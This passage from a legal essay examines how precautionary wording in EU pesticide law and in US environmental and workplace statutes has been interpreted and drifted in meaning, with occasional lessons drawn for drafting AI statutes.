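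The court relied first on the words "period sufficient". It interpreted them, in light of the precautionary principle, to mean exactly the time needed to finish the procedure for that particular substance. The text strongly supports this reading, because an extension is not sufficient to examine the application if officials expect to need another one next year.

The court had less textual support for two other limits. It held that extensions are "exceptional" and may not be "applied automatically, still less systematically", but that first word does not appear in Article 17, and the court accepted that the wording does not rule out repeat extensions. It also held that extensions may not keep a substance on the market for a period that "greatly exceeds" that of the initial approval, but it gave no figure. The judges inferred both limits from the cycle of expiry and reassessment, which would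 have little practical effect if the Commission could postpone every expiry indefinitely.

The court also insisted on considering the extensions together. If judges reviewed each one in isolation, the fifth would always look as harmless as the first. Considering them together is a good way to review a routine series of small decisions.

The phrase "beyond the control of the applicant" was harder to interpret because the language versions differ. The French text refers to the applicant's *volonté*, or intent, while the German refers to something closer to responsibility. The Commission treated a delay as beyond the producer's control whenever a public authority had contributed to it. The court rejected this and held that the Commission must check whether the producer also contributed, for example by supplying poor data, even if the producer met every deadline and did not mean to cause delay.

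### Was it only a backlog?

The Commission denied granting indefinite extensions. It conceded that member states had trouble meeting deadlines, but argued that such "systemic problems" could not make an extension unlawful. By this account, the extensions resulted from staff shortages and slow processing of files, not from a change in policy.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) acknowledges that authorities frequently miss legal deadlines and that national authorities lack the resources for their tasks. For glyphosate, the Commission cited an unprecedented amount of scientific literature. Article 17 also says that a decision extending the approval "shall" be adopted when its conditions are met, and the court agreed that a producer should not lose an approval unexpectedly because officials are late.

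A backlog can still cause drift, because drift does not require intent. But the backlog explains the first extension for boscalid better than the fifth. By then the Commission was also defending the extensions by interpreting the law to mean that their number was irrelevant and that any official delay excused the producer. Since some authority is nearly always late, that interpretation left the condition about the applicant with almost no effect. The Commission was therefore requiring less precaution than the text called for.

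An incomplete file is a weaker reason for an extension than a shortage of staff. If a producer's poor file caused the delay, the delay was within the producer's control, and Article 17 gives no ground for an extension. In *EU Court severely limits the possibilities for the European Commission to extend*, a statement on the dimoxystrobin ruling, PAN Europe accuses the industry of submitting incomplete files and so delaying reassessments by up to ten years. The Commission replied in the glyphosate case that requests for more data are a normal part of any renewal, and that a large file shows diligence.

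Neither account is proven. The General Court found only that the Commission had failed to investigate, not that any producer had caused a delay. Producers' incentives probably differ between substances. A producer that expects renewal, which can last 15 years, gains from a quick decision, while one that expects refusal gains from every extra year of sales. Delays kept dimoxystrobin on the market through at least six extensions before it lost its approval.

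### Cypermethrin: measures in place of evidence

In 2018 EFSA identified four critical areas of concern about cypermethrin, an insecticide. The Commission asked EFSA about possible safety measures, and in November 2021 renewed the approval until January 2029 with conditions. PAN Europe asked for a review, the Commission refused, and the group sued.

The General Court first sided with the Commission. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2024) reports that the General Court held that EFSA's conclusions do not bind the Commission, which may renew an approval despite serious concerns if it imposes measures that reduce the risk "actually and not theoretically". On appeal in December 2025, the Court of Justice kept the light standard of review for complex scientific questions but found that the General Court had not ensured the Commission had the evidence it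 needed. The Court of Justice annulled part of the Commission's refusal on four points.

One danger was to insects and similar animals living outside the sprayed field. The Commission relied on measures to reduce pesticide drift, including a 99% cut that PAN Europe's *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved* describes as unrealistic. The Commission argued that member states could check whether the measures were feasible when they authorised products. The Court held that the Commission itself must check this before it renews an approval, because the regulation requires a safe use in realistic conditions.

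Cypermethrin is a mixture of eight isomers, molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements, and an application had to include their proportions and relative activity. Nobody had shown that the application contained these data, yet the Commission renewed the approval and asked for information on the isomers afterwards. Article 6(f), quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour* (2025), allows the Commission to request such "confirmatory" information only where new requirements arise during the assessment or new scientific knowledge emerges. The Court held that the Commission could not use this power to obtain data that should have been provided at the start.

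The Court also found no proof that anyone had assessed the long-term toxicity of a finished product containing cypermethrin, though the General Court had presumed that someone had. The Court of Justice repeated from *Blaise* that nobody may presume pesticides to be harmless, and added that this applies even to products already on the market. The fourth point concerned whether the batches used in the studies were representative. The rapporteur was satisfied that they were, but EFSA was not, and the General Court had not explained why the rapporteur's view should prevail.

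PAN Europe had also argued that the Commission ignored evidence gaps on hormone disruption, but the Court did not annul the refusal on that ground. PAN Europe's *Advocate General slams Commission’s handling of Cypermethrin case* reports that the Court's adviser had not accepted the argument either. The group succeeded mainly where the regulation required a particular finding or piece of data that the Commission could not point to.

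### Emergency authorisations

Article 53 lets a member state authorise a pesticide for up to 120 days when no other reasonable means can contain a danger to crops. After the Commission banned outdoor use of three neonicotinoids in 2018, Belgium used this power to allow seeds treated with them, including sugar beet seeds. PAN Europe and others challenged the Belgian decisions.

In January 2023, in Case C-162/21, the Court of Justice held that Article 53 does not let a state authorise treated seeds that an EU regulation expressly prohibits. Belgium had some support in a recital that envisages emergency use of products that do not meet the regulation's conditions. But Article 53 is an exception to the usual authorisation requirement, and the Court saw no sign that legislators also meant it to let states override an express ban. It supported this reading with the precautionary principle and the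 priority of health and the environment over crop production.

The reach of the ruling is less certain. In a letter to the Commission, *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026), PAN Europe interprets it as covering every pesticide or use that the EU has banned for health or environmental reasons. The ruling's reasoning supports that interpretation, but the case concerned an express ban on treated seeds, so a government could try to argue that the ruling does not cover a substance that merely failed to obtain approval.

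According to the same letter, Belgium in 2026 permitted uses of cypermethrin that the EU had banned in 2021, and Spain and Greece allowed abamectin, another insecticide, in open fields, although EU rules allow it only in closed spaces. The abamectin permits look especially hard to defend because they contradict an express restriction. PAN Europe adds that the Commission's guidance on emergency authorisations had been "under review" for at least two years, and that new EFSA protocols still list emergency use as an option for substances that failed the safety criteria. If that is right, national officials who follow the protocols could continue the practice that the Court rejected.

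### Which words constrained the agencies

As in *Blaise*, the general clause on precaution mattered mainly because it led judges to read specific words strictly, here "sufficient", "control", "established" and "realistic". Judges could then check the file for, respectively, a reason for the length of an extension, an inquiry into the producer's conduct, a toxicity assessment, and a safety measure that farmers could actually carry out.

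The rules set deadlines for almost every stage of a renewal, but authorities missed them for years with little consequence. The expiry date had more effect because missing it would have taken the product off the market. The Commission therefore had to adopt a public decision each time, which the associations could challenge. If an AI statute required an evaluation within six months but let the system stay in use when the evaluators were late, its deadline would be weak in the same way as those for the renewal stages.

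A limit in Article 17 on the number of extensions or their total length could have prevented much of the dispute. The General Court supplied a limit, but its wording, "greatly exceeds", is vague. A fixed maximum of, say, two years would have forced the Commission to decide on the available evidence or ask legislators for more time, though some producers would have lost approvals through no fault of their own.

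### What the Commission did in 2026

The European Commission answered the cypermethrin judgment on 13 July 2026 in its *Décision de la Commission relative à la demande de réexamen interne* (2026), accepting that PAN Europe's four objections were well founded on the information available in 2021. It left the approval in place but opened a review under Article 21, which allows it to reconsider an approval at any time. It set no date for finishing the review.

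PAN Europe's *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement* calls the delay unacceptable. The group says the Court declared the renewal illegal, and that the Commission took seven months to start a lengthy procedure that keeps the insecticide on sale. The Commission says the judgment required it only to re-examine the objections and give a new answer. That is closer to what the Court ordered, because the Court annulled part of the Commission's refusal to review the renewal and left the renewal itself in force.

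The choice of procedure still matters a great deal. If nobody has tested a product's long-term toxicity when its active substance comes up for renewal, the Commission must refuse, because safety has not been established. Under Article 21, the same gap leaves the approval in place until the Commission concludes that the substance no longer meets the criteria. The Commission does not have to prove harm, as the neonicotinoid case showed, but it must justify that conclusion. Cypermethrin's producers thus kept an approval that the 2021 evidence did not justify, and the burden of acting moved to the authority.

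The extension rulings have had a mixed effect. In a letter of May 2026, PAN Europe accepts that the Commission now tries to justify extensions case by case. But it also reports that new drafts would extend many approvals, some for substances that EFSA has identified as hormone disruptors. It says extensions had already more than doubled the approval periods of two pesticides, deltamethrin and chlorotoluron. Further extensions of those two would be hard to reconcile with the court's limit on total length, however carefully the Commission explains them.

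A proposed change in the law may make much of this dispute obsolete. On 16 December 2025 the Commission published Omnibus X, a package on food and feed safety. *Food and feed omnibus* (Giufrè, 2026) describes it as rewriting ten EU laws at once. It would replace many time-limited pesticide approvals with indefinite ones. The staff document argues that authorities spend significant resources on systematic renewals "without corresponding improvements in safety outcomes", and maintains that the package would not lower the level of protection. The Commission was already preparing the package before the November judgments went against it, so the package was not simply a response to them.

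The argument about resources is reasonable for substances that pass every review easily, but weaker for those like dimoxystrobin, which lost its approval when it finally came up for a decision. According to Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026), scientists and doctors who want Parliament to pause the reform also dispute the need for it. They cite a written answer in which EFSA said that a modest increase in its resources could significantly speed up work on the backlog.

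The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 30 September 2026. PAN Europe's *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026) says the position would lengthen approvals, broaden exceptions and give users more time to use up banned products. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026) reports that the Council aims to cut paperwork while keeping existing standards. It also reports stricter limits on residues of hazardous pesticides. These descriptions can both be true, since a package can tighten the rules on residues while loosening those on approvals.

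Omnibus X is an amendment rather than a gradual drift in practice, so its opponents have had a text to oppose. In November, 52 medical and learned societies called for an independent assessment, and Boursorama's *Pesticides* (2026) reports that Parliament has put off its vote until 2027. If the change passes, the limits the General Court placed on extensions will matter much less, because an approval without an expiry date needs no extension. To remove a doubtful substance, the Commission would usually have to open a review and justify a withdrawal, whereas it can now let the approval expire.

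## Caution without the word: absolute and evaluative standards in US law

US statutes seldom name the precautionary principle. Congress usually uses more ordinary words to tell agencies how cautious to be. Often it sets an evaluative standard, which requires an agency to judge whether something is "safe" or will "endanger" people. Occasionally it writes an absolute rule, under which one finding of fact decides the result. The best-known absolute rule bans any food additive that an agency finds to cause cancer, however small the risk.

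### Lead in petrol

Refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 to raise its octane rating. By the 1970s cars produced about 90% of the lead in American air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children ate flaking lead paint. Once lead is in the blood, its source is impossible to tell, so it was hard to prove that exhaust fumes had harmed a particular person.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 EPA concluded that leaded petrol presented "a significant risk of harm", particularly to city children. It ordered refiners to cut the lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon.

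The manufacturers argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies, first ruled for them (Environmental Law Reporter, *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, 1975). The full court reversed that ruling by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

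The majority started from the ordinary meaning of "endanger". A hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a law that regulates danger must allow action before any harm occurs. The majority called such a law "a precautionary statute". The judges also pointed to another section of the Act, on national air quality standards, which applied to pollutants that have "an adverse effect" on health. That section required actual harm, and they assumed that Congress had chosen different words on purpose.

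One manufacturer argued that the harm must at least be probable. The majority refused to set a required level of probability, because danger depends on both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. This reasoning resembles an expected-harm calculation, in which a 1% chance of poisoning 10,000 children counts as much as a 50% chance of poisoning 200, although the court did not ask EPA to calculate expected harm. The majority relied on a case about asbestos-like mining waste in Lake Superior, where another appeals court had acted on an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" because the feared harm was cancer.

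An early House bill would have required EPA to base health restrictions on "specific findings" from medical and scientific evidence. Congress dropped that requirement but kept a duty to make findings where a fuel damages emission-control devices. The majority inferred from this difference that deciding whether a health risk is great enough to justify a restriction is partly a policy judgement, which EPA may make without proving every step.

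### "May reasonably be anticipated to endanger"

The word "will" was the weakest point in the majority's reading because it suggests more certainty than a risk provides. Congress removed it in 1977, and the Act now covers pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. A House committee report endorsed the approach in *Ethyl*. Congress also put the new phrase into the section on air quality standards, which the court had just described as not precautionary. This was a change to the text rather than a gradual reinterpretation of it, but it shows that legislators can use new wording to protect an interpretation they like.

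Congress also put the phrase in section 202, which covers emissions from new vehicles. In 1999, campaigners petitioned EPA to regulate greenhouse gases under that section. EPA refused in 2003, arguing that it had no power to do so and that regulation would be unwise even if it did, partly because the science was uncertain. A brief opposing the refusal, available on the website of the environmental group NRDC, cites *Ethyl* throughout.

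The Supreme Court ruled against EPA by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held that greenhouse gases fall within the Clean Air Act's broad definition of "air pollutant", and that "residual uncertainty" did not justify a refusal to decide. EPA could refuse to decide on scientific grounds only if the uncertainty was so profound that it prevented a reasoned judgement about danger. This rule resembles the Rio Declaration's sentence on scientific certainty, although the Act contains no such sentence.

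In 2009 EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare through climate change. EPA based its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles on this endangerment finding, which the D.C. Circuit upheld in 2012. The amount of evidence that the Clean Air Act required had hardly changed since 1977, but EPA was now applying the Act to gases that warm the whole planet rather than to a poison that people breathe. Opponents later attacked the finding on that point.

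### Benzene: a threshold the text did not contain

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 seems at least as cautious as the Clean Air Act. For toxic materials, the Secretary of Labor must set the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible", that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health", even after a working lifetime of exposure.

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets these standards for the secretary, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but the evidence at or below 10 parts per million was thin. In one study of 594 workers, three had died of leukaemia, compared with an expected 0.2. The study did not present this as proof, because the three had probably worked with other suspected carcinogens. OSHA relied instead on a general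 policy. Unless someone proved that a carcinogen had a safe level, the agency assumed it had none and set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet.

The Supreme Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four, but no single line of reasoning won a majority. Justice Stevens (1980) wrote the leading opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. He relied on another section of the Act, which defines a standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people call driving a car unsafe. OSHA therefore had to show that benzene at 10 parts per million posed a "significant risk" before it could lower the limit.

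Stevens illustrated the threshold with two examples. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that if regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He left OSHA to decide about risks between these two figures, which differ by a factor of a million. Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion that contains these examples.

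OSHA had the burden of showing that a significant risk was "more likely than not" to exist, but it did not have to show that workers would probably fall ill. Good evidence of a one-in-a-thousand risk could be enough. OSHA could also make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, Justice Powell would also have required a reasonable relation between costs and benefits, and Justice Rehnquist thought the provision on toxic materials was unconstitutional because it gave OSHA too little guidance. Justice Marshall wrote for the four dissenters in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* that the leading opinion "ignores the plain meaning" of the Act.

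Marshall had the better argument on the text. The provision on toxic materials is more specific than the general definition, and "no employee" is hard to reconcile with tolerating small risks. Stevens pointed out that Congress had changed "any impairment" to "material impairment" while drafting the provision, but that change concerns the severity of an injury, not its likelihood. His stronger reasons came from outside the provision. The new limit required about $266 million in investment to reduce the exposure of some 35,000 workers, and he feared that OSHA's reading would give the agency almost unlimited power over industry, perhaps more than the Constitution allows Congress to delegate.

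In *Ethyl*, "significant risk" was the reason EPA could act without proof of harm, but four years later, in the benzene case, it was something OSHA had to prove. OSHA later applied this test to dust in cottonseed oil mills. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, all the medical experts agreed that the dust was biologically active and recommended medical checks for workers. The Secretary of Labor nevertheless found too little evidence of a significant risk that stricter exposure limits would substantially reduce.

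The word "feasible" in the Occupational Safety and Health Act strengthened protection for workers by limiting the role of cost. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust and held that the Act did not require the agency to compare costs and benefits, because "feasible" means only that industry can comply.

### The Delaney clause

Congress adopted an absolute rule for food additives in 1958. Under the Delaney clause, regulators may not treat an additive as safe if it "is found to induce cancer" in people or animals. Regulators had recently allowed small amounts of a carcinogenic pesticide, Aramite, in food. Representative James Delaney wanted that door "slammed shut and locked", and scientists told Congress they could not identify a safe dose of a carcinogen.

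Regulators applied the clause literally for thirty years. In 1988 EPA found that four pesticides (benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin) caused cancer, but kept the regulations that allowed their residues in foods such as raisins and tomato products. It reasoned that the risk was *de minimis*, or too small to matter legally.

EPA had a sensible argument for this exception. The clause did not apply to raw food, where the law tolerated some carcinogenic residues. It applied to processed food only if processing raised the residue's concentration above the limit for the raw crop. Strict enforcement could therefore ban a pesticide that concentrates in raisins while allowing a more dangerous one that does not. The National Academy of Sciences had called this the "Delaney paradox" in a 1987 report.

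Judge Schroeder, writing for a federal appeals court in California, rejected the exception in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). The court held that EPA has no discretion under the clause once it has found that an additive causes cancer. Schroeder acknowledged that critics considered the clause unwise, but wrote that any change was "for Congress to direct". The D.C. Circuit had reached the same result in 1987 under a nearly identical clause on colour additives. One of the dyes in that case carried an estimated lifetime cancer risk of at most one in 19 billion, far below the risk Stevens gave as his example of an insignificant one.

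Regulators still decide which tests are "appropriate" and whether the results show that a substance causes cancer. Because a ban follows automatically from that finding, an agency that wants to avoid one has a reason to dispute the finding.

In August 1996, four years after *Les v. Reilly*, the Food Quality Protection Act, which EPA says passed unanimously, moved all pesticide residues out of the clause. They now have to meet an evaluative standard, "a reasonable certainty of no harm". This relaxed the rule in part, but the Act was stricter in other ways. The new standard also covers raw food, where EPA had been able to weigh a cancer risk against a pesticide's benefits. The Act also required EPA to review every existing limit within ten years and consider whether some groups, such as children, were especially vulnerable.

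The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* corrects the widespread report that the 1996 law repealed the Delaney clause, which still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used the version for colour additives to withdraw approval of the food dye Red No. 3 because it causes cancer in male rats, although the agency did not believe the dye put people at risk.

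### What absolute wording costs

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 had a similar history. It required federal agencies to ensure that their actions did "not jeopardize" a protected species. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied those words literally and stopped a dam that had already cost $100 million, to protect the snail darter, a small fish. The following year Congress exempted the dam and amended the Act, which now requires agencies to ensure only that an action "is not likely to jeopardize" a species.

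In both cases a court enforced an absolute text as written, and Congress weakened it within a few years. Congress has never replaced the benzene provision, which sets an evaluative standard, but since 1980 employers and workers have been subject to a threshold that is not in its text. Congress is more likely to repeal an absolute text, whereas courts are more likely to change the meaning of an evaluative one while it stays in force.

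Two examples cannot show how often this happens. The Delaney clause governed pesticide residues for 38 years before Congress changed it. Repeal also has an advantage for a rule's supporters, because legislators have to vote for the repeal in public, whereas EPA's exception for trivial risks began as an agency policy statement. The trade-off is hardest for harms that scientists can detect at ever lower levels, because a ban on "any" risk covers more each time tests improve, even if nothing has become more dangerous.

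### Whales and the benefit of the doubt

The softer wording of the Endangered Species Act led to a dispute over the North Atlantic right whale, of which about 368 remained. The National Marine Fisheries Service had to give an expert opinion on whether the federal lobster fishery was likely to jeopardise the species. Between 2010 and 2018, investigators confirmed only two deaths or serious injuries from entanglement in US fishing gear. But they could not trace most entanglements to any country, and most deaths probably went unseen.

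The Service filled these gaps with cautious assumptions and estimated that the lobster and Jonah crab fisheries killed about 46 whales a decade. It acknowledged that its projections of the whale population were "very likely" too pessimistic, but said it had to give the species the "benefit of the doubt", a phrase from a congressional committee's report on the 1979 amendment. The resulting restrictions would cost lobstermen $50 million to $90 million over six years.

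In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the lobstermen in an opinion by Judge Ginsburg. The phrase in the report could not bind the Service because Congress votes on bills, not the reports that accompany them. The Act's standard is what is "likely", which Ginsburg read as more likely than not, and it requires the best data available, not the most pessimistic. When Congress wants a precautionary principle, he wrote, "it says so". His example was the Clean Air Act, which requires air quality standards to have "an adequate margin of safety".

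The EU's Court of Justice read "likely" very differently in *Waddenzee*, where an effect on a protected site was likely unless objective information excluded it. In the gene-editing case, the court also gave weight to a directive's recital, but EU legislators adopt recitals with the rest of a directive, whereas US legislators do not enact committee reports. A drafter who wants regulators to resolve doubts in favour of safety should say so in the operative text.

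Ginsburg was right that the report could not create a duty. He was less convincing in holding that the Service could not choose cautious assumptions even at its own discretion, because the Act does not specify how to choose between plausible estimates. He added that if nobody can make a reasoned prediction about an effect, the Service must disregard it. That rule is also a presumption, in favour of the fishery, and he took it from the Service's own regulations rather than from the Act.

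### Who may reinterpret after Loper Bright

The Service had also argued that the Act's silence about uncertainty left the choice to the agency. For forty years that argument had a strong basis in *Chevron* (1984), a Supreme Court ruling under which courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered. An agency could later adopt a different reasonable interpretation if it explained why. The meaning of a vague word could therefore change after an election without any change in the text.

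The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case herring fishermen brought over a rule from the same fisheries service. Judges must now find a statute's best reading themselves, even when the statute is ambiguous. They may learn from an agency's view, especially one it has held consistently since the law was new, but they do not have to accept it.

This moves the power to reinterpret a precautionary standard from agencies to courts. An agency can no longer widen or narrow a word like "endanger" just because both readings are reasonable. Once a court has chosen a narrow reading, only a higher court or Congress can replace it, even if the agency wants a more cautious one.

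After *Loper Bright*, courts still defer to agencies on factual questions, as EU courts do on complex science. The Supreme Court also accepted that Congress may give an agency discretion through words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". The vehicle section of the Clean Air Act refers to pollution that, in the EPA Administrator's "judgment", may reasonably be anticipated to endanger health. EPA therefore probably keeps much of its freedom to decide how much danger justifies regulation, but it has much less freedom to decide which kinds of pollution the section covers.

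### The endangerment finding again

On 12 February 2026, EPA rescinded the 2009 endangerment finding and repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles from model year 2012 onwards, according to Morgan Lewis' *EPA Rescinds 2009 Endangerment Finding, Eliminates Federal Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards* (2026). Jackson Walker's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards* describes a strategy of contesting EPA's legal authority instead of debating climate science.

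EPA now reads the Act as giving it no power to set vehicle standards to address global climate change, according to Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*. In its 2025 proposal, EPA argued that "air pollution" in section 202 means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. EPA also invokes the major questions doctrine, according to Nashashibi's *EPA Rescinds Motor Vehicle GHG Endangerment Finding, Repeals Federal Emissions Standards*. Under that doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency decision of vast economic and political importance.

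The precautionary phrase therefore made no difference. Congress had lowered the threshold of danger in 1977, but EPA avoided the lower threshold by narrowing the kind of pollution it applies to. An AI statute with a low threshold for "danger" could fail in the same way if it did not specify which systems or harms it covered.

*Massachusetts v. EPA* is the main obstacle for the agency, because the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and saw no sign that Congress meant to exclude them. *Loper Bright* left earlier rulings of this kind in place. EPA can reply that the 2007 case did not decide what "air pollution" means in section 202, and that the Court has since developed the major questions doctrine. The first point is arguable, but distinguishing an air pollutant from air pollution is a weak basis for excluding the gases altogether.

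Opponents filed the first challenge in the D.C. Circuit on 18 February. In April the court decided to deal with procedural motions before scheduling the main arguments, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026). Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects the court of stalling until a new president takes office in 2029. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that environmental and health groups sued in June over the procedure EPA had used. On 29 July about 20 states, with several cities and environmental groups, asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes their complaint that EPA had changed its analysis of whether vehicle limits would be "futile" without first disclosing the new methods and data. By mid-August the court had set no timetable for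 the main arguments.

If the courts accept EPA's reading of the Act, a later administration could not restore the finding by reading "air pollution" broadly again, as it could have tried to do under *Chevron*. Congress would have to amend the Act. If the courts reject that reading and EPA's other legal arguments, an administration that still wanted to remove the finding would have to argue that greenhouse gases cannot reasonably be anticipated to endanger anyone. *Ethyl* and the 1977 wording make that argument much harder to defend.

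## How far the wording explains the outcome

The wording of a precautionary clause may affect what courts and agencies do with it less than drafters assume. The supreme courts of India and Canada considered almost the same sentence on scientific certainty, but only India's reversed the burden of proof. In the United States, the EPA regulated greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act in 2009 and said in 2026 that it had no power to do so, although the disputed phrase had not changed.

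The claim that the text drives drift depends on three premises:

1. Courts and agencies attend to a clause's words when they decide what it requires.
2. Where the words differ, the later readings differ too, and the difference in words comes first.
3. No other difference between the cases accounts for the result.

### How much text there is to follow

Some judges follow the wording. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber let poorer states invoke their limited means under one duty but not under another in the same paragraph, because only the first cited Principle 15. In *Les v. Reilly* a US court enforced a ban on carcinogens and said that critics who thought the ban unwise should take their objections to Congress.

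Often, though, legislators give little guidance on precaution. *Precaution and innovation* (2020), a policy brief from the EU-funded research project RECIPES, counts 135 EU legal acts from 2000 to 2019 that use the term "precautionary principle". Of the 94 still in force in July 2019, only 27 use it in an operative provision. The others mention it only in recitals or annexes. Few of the 94 try to define the principle, and even the 27 seldom explain how to apply it to the matter at hand.

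De Smedt and Vos (2022), whose chapter draws on the RECIPES findings, argue that EU judgments discuss the precautionary principle in considerably more detail than legislation does. Ferri (2025) finds this convincing in *The ‘Antechamber’ of Emergencies*. If most of the detail comes from judges, the wording of the legislation cannot explain most of that detail.

Close votes also give reason for caution about the first premise. The judges in *Ethyl*, the benzene case and *Massachusetts v. EPA* all divided five to four. When nine judges read the same statute and split almost evenly, they cannot all have been following its plain meaning. The wording may still have limited them to two or three plausible readings, which helps a drafter but does not let the drafter control the result.

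### Same words, different results

The Rio sentence on scientific certainty is the best test of the second premise, because so many courts have used it or a close variant. Courts relying on it reversed the burden of proof in India, shifted it conditionally in New South Wales and did not shift it in Canada. In 2023, two Australian federal judges held that it does not directly apply to approvals. The versions differ slightly, but nothing in the differences suggests four different rules.

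The courts disagreed mostly about who must prove what, and the Rio sentence doesn't assign the burden of proof. Had it placed the burden on one side, the Indian and Australian judges would have had to invent much less. The comparison therefore shows that leaving the burden unassigned allows disagreement, but it is not evidence that judges would have ignored an express rule.

The opposite comparison is harder to answer. Four bodies of law with quite different texts have arrived at roughly the same demand for evidence:

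- The EU treaty does not define precaution, and EU courts require more than conjecture but less than proof.
- The New South Wales court, applying a version of the Rio sentence, requires "reasonable scientific plausibility".
- International courts, applying a general duty of due diligence, look for "plausible indications" of a risk.
- The US Supreme Court, applying a workplace safety law that does not mention precaution, requires evidence of a "significant risk".

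These tests vary in strictness, and the American one is probably the most demanding. Still, all of them require more than fear alone but less than proof of harm.

### The objection that precaution forbids everything

One reason for this convergence may be a problem that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He criticizes a strong precautionary principle, which requires action against a possible harm even if the evidence is weak. Precautions carry risks too. Closing nuclear power stations may mean burning more coal, and holding back a new drug for more tests leaves some patients untreated. A principle that forbids the drug because it might cause harm must also forbid the delay for the same reason. It therefore forbids every option, including doing nothing. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks, usually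 the vivid or unfamiliar ones, and overlook the rest.

In *Arbitrary and Capricious*, their study of EU rulings, Marchant and Mossman (2005) also ask, if the precautionary principle applies to any risk at all, "how can any product ever be approved?"

The usual reply to the argument that precaution forbids every option is that legal clauses are rarely that strong, because they have triggers and qualifiers. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration applies only to threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Banning a fuel additive may make driving slightly more expensive, but that is not such a threat to the environment, so the principle applies to the additive and not to the ban. The word "cost-effective" also excludes some precautions. A clause that only permits precaution, such as Article 10(6) of the Cartagena Protocol, cannot forbid every option.

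This reply rebuts the charge of incoherence for most clauses, but it fails where both choices carry a grave risk, as with golden rice. A clause that protects only the environment avoids the contradiction by ignoring the harm to children who lack vitamin A. Article 191(3) TFEU handles the case better because it requires the Union to consider the benefits and costs of "action or lack of action". But an authority that follows it compares the risks on both sides, which is close to what Sunstein wanted.

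Sunstein's objection also suggests why courts impose limits that are not in the text. A judge cannot apply an unlimited principle to every risk, and so has to find a limit. The *Pfizer* court did this when it rejected a policy of "zero risk", and Justice Preston did it in *Telstra* when he required "considerable" uncertainty. If legislators leave out the trigger in the hope of stronger precaution, a court may write one.

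### What the systematic studies found

Writers can easily pick famous cases that suit an argument, so wider surveys are a useful check. Marchant and Mossman identified sixty EU rulings that cited the precautionary principle up to February 2004. They judged the principle central to 14 of them, and the side relying on it won seven of those. Where the principle played a minor role and the court decided the point, the side relying on it won 25 times out of 34. By their count, only one ruling, *Artegodan*, tried to define the principle. They conclude that the courts applied it in an "arbitrary and unprincipled manner".

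The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. Three more wins among the 14 central cases would have almost closed the gap. A court may also give precaution a minor role because another rule already decides the case the same way, which would produce more wins in such cases without any arbitrariness. Marchant and Mossman openly criticize the principle, and the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, supported their research. Still, their count shows that results varied widely under the same treaty phrase, so the phrase alone cannot explain them.

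In *The Precautionary Principle in Court*, Janssen and van Asselt analysed EU rulings after *Pfizer* and found patterns and inconsistencies in how the courts used the principle. A follow-up article, *Handling Uncertain Risks* (2016), examined later judgments, chiefly four about pesticides, a fuel additive and the registration of chemicals, to see whether the patterns had continued. It warns that the principle could become an "empty tool". Close reading of this kind can show that courts contradict themselves, but it can't show how often they do so.

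*Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) is the study most directly relevant to wording. Garnett and Parsons searched the EU's legal database and found 109 judgments containing the phrase "precautionary principle". They narrowed these to 35 disputes between member states and the EU and chose four of them, then added eight directives and regulations and three regulatory decisions. They graded all 15 cases as strong, moderate or weak applications of precaution, according to the severity of the harm, the evidence required and the action taken.

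Three of the eight laws were graded strong, three moderate and two weak. The seven judgments and regulatory decisions varied much less. Five were graded weak because they required firm evidence of harm, and the ban on British beef was the main exception. Garnett and Parsons attribute some of this consistency to precedent, which counts against the view that the wording decides the outcome. But the four judgments did not interpret the eight laws, so the study cannot show how judges would have interpreted the stronger ones.

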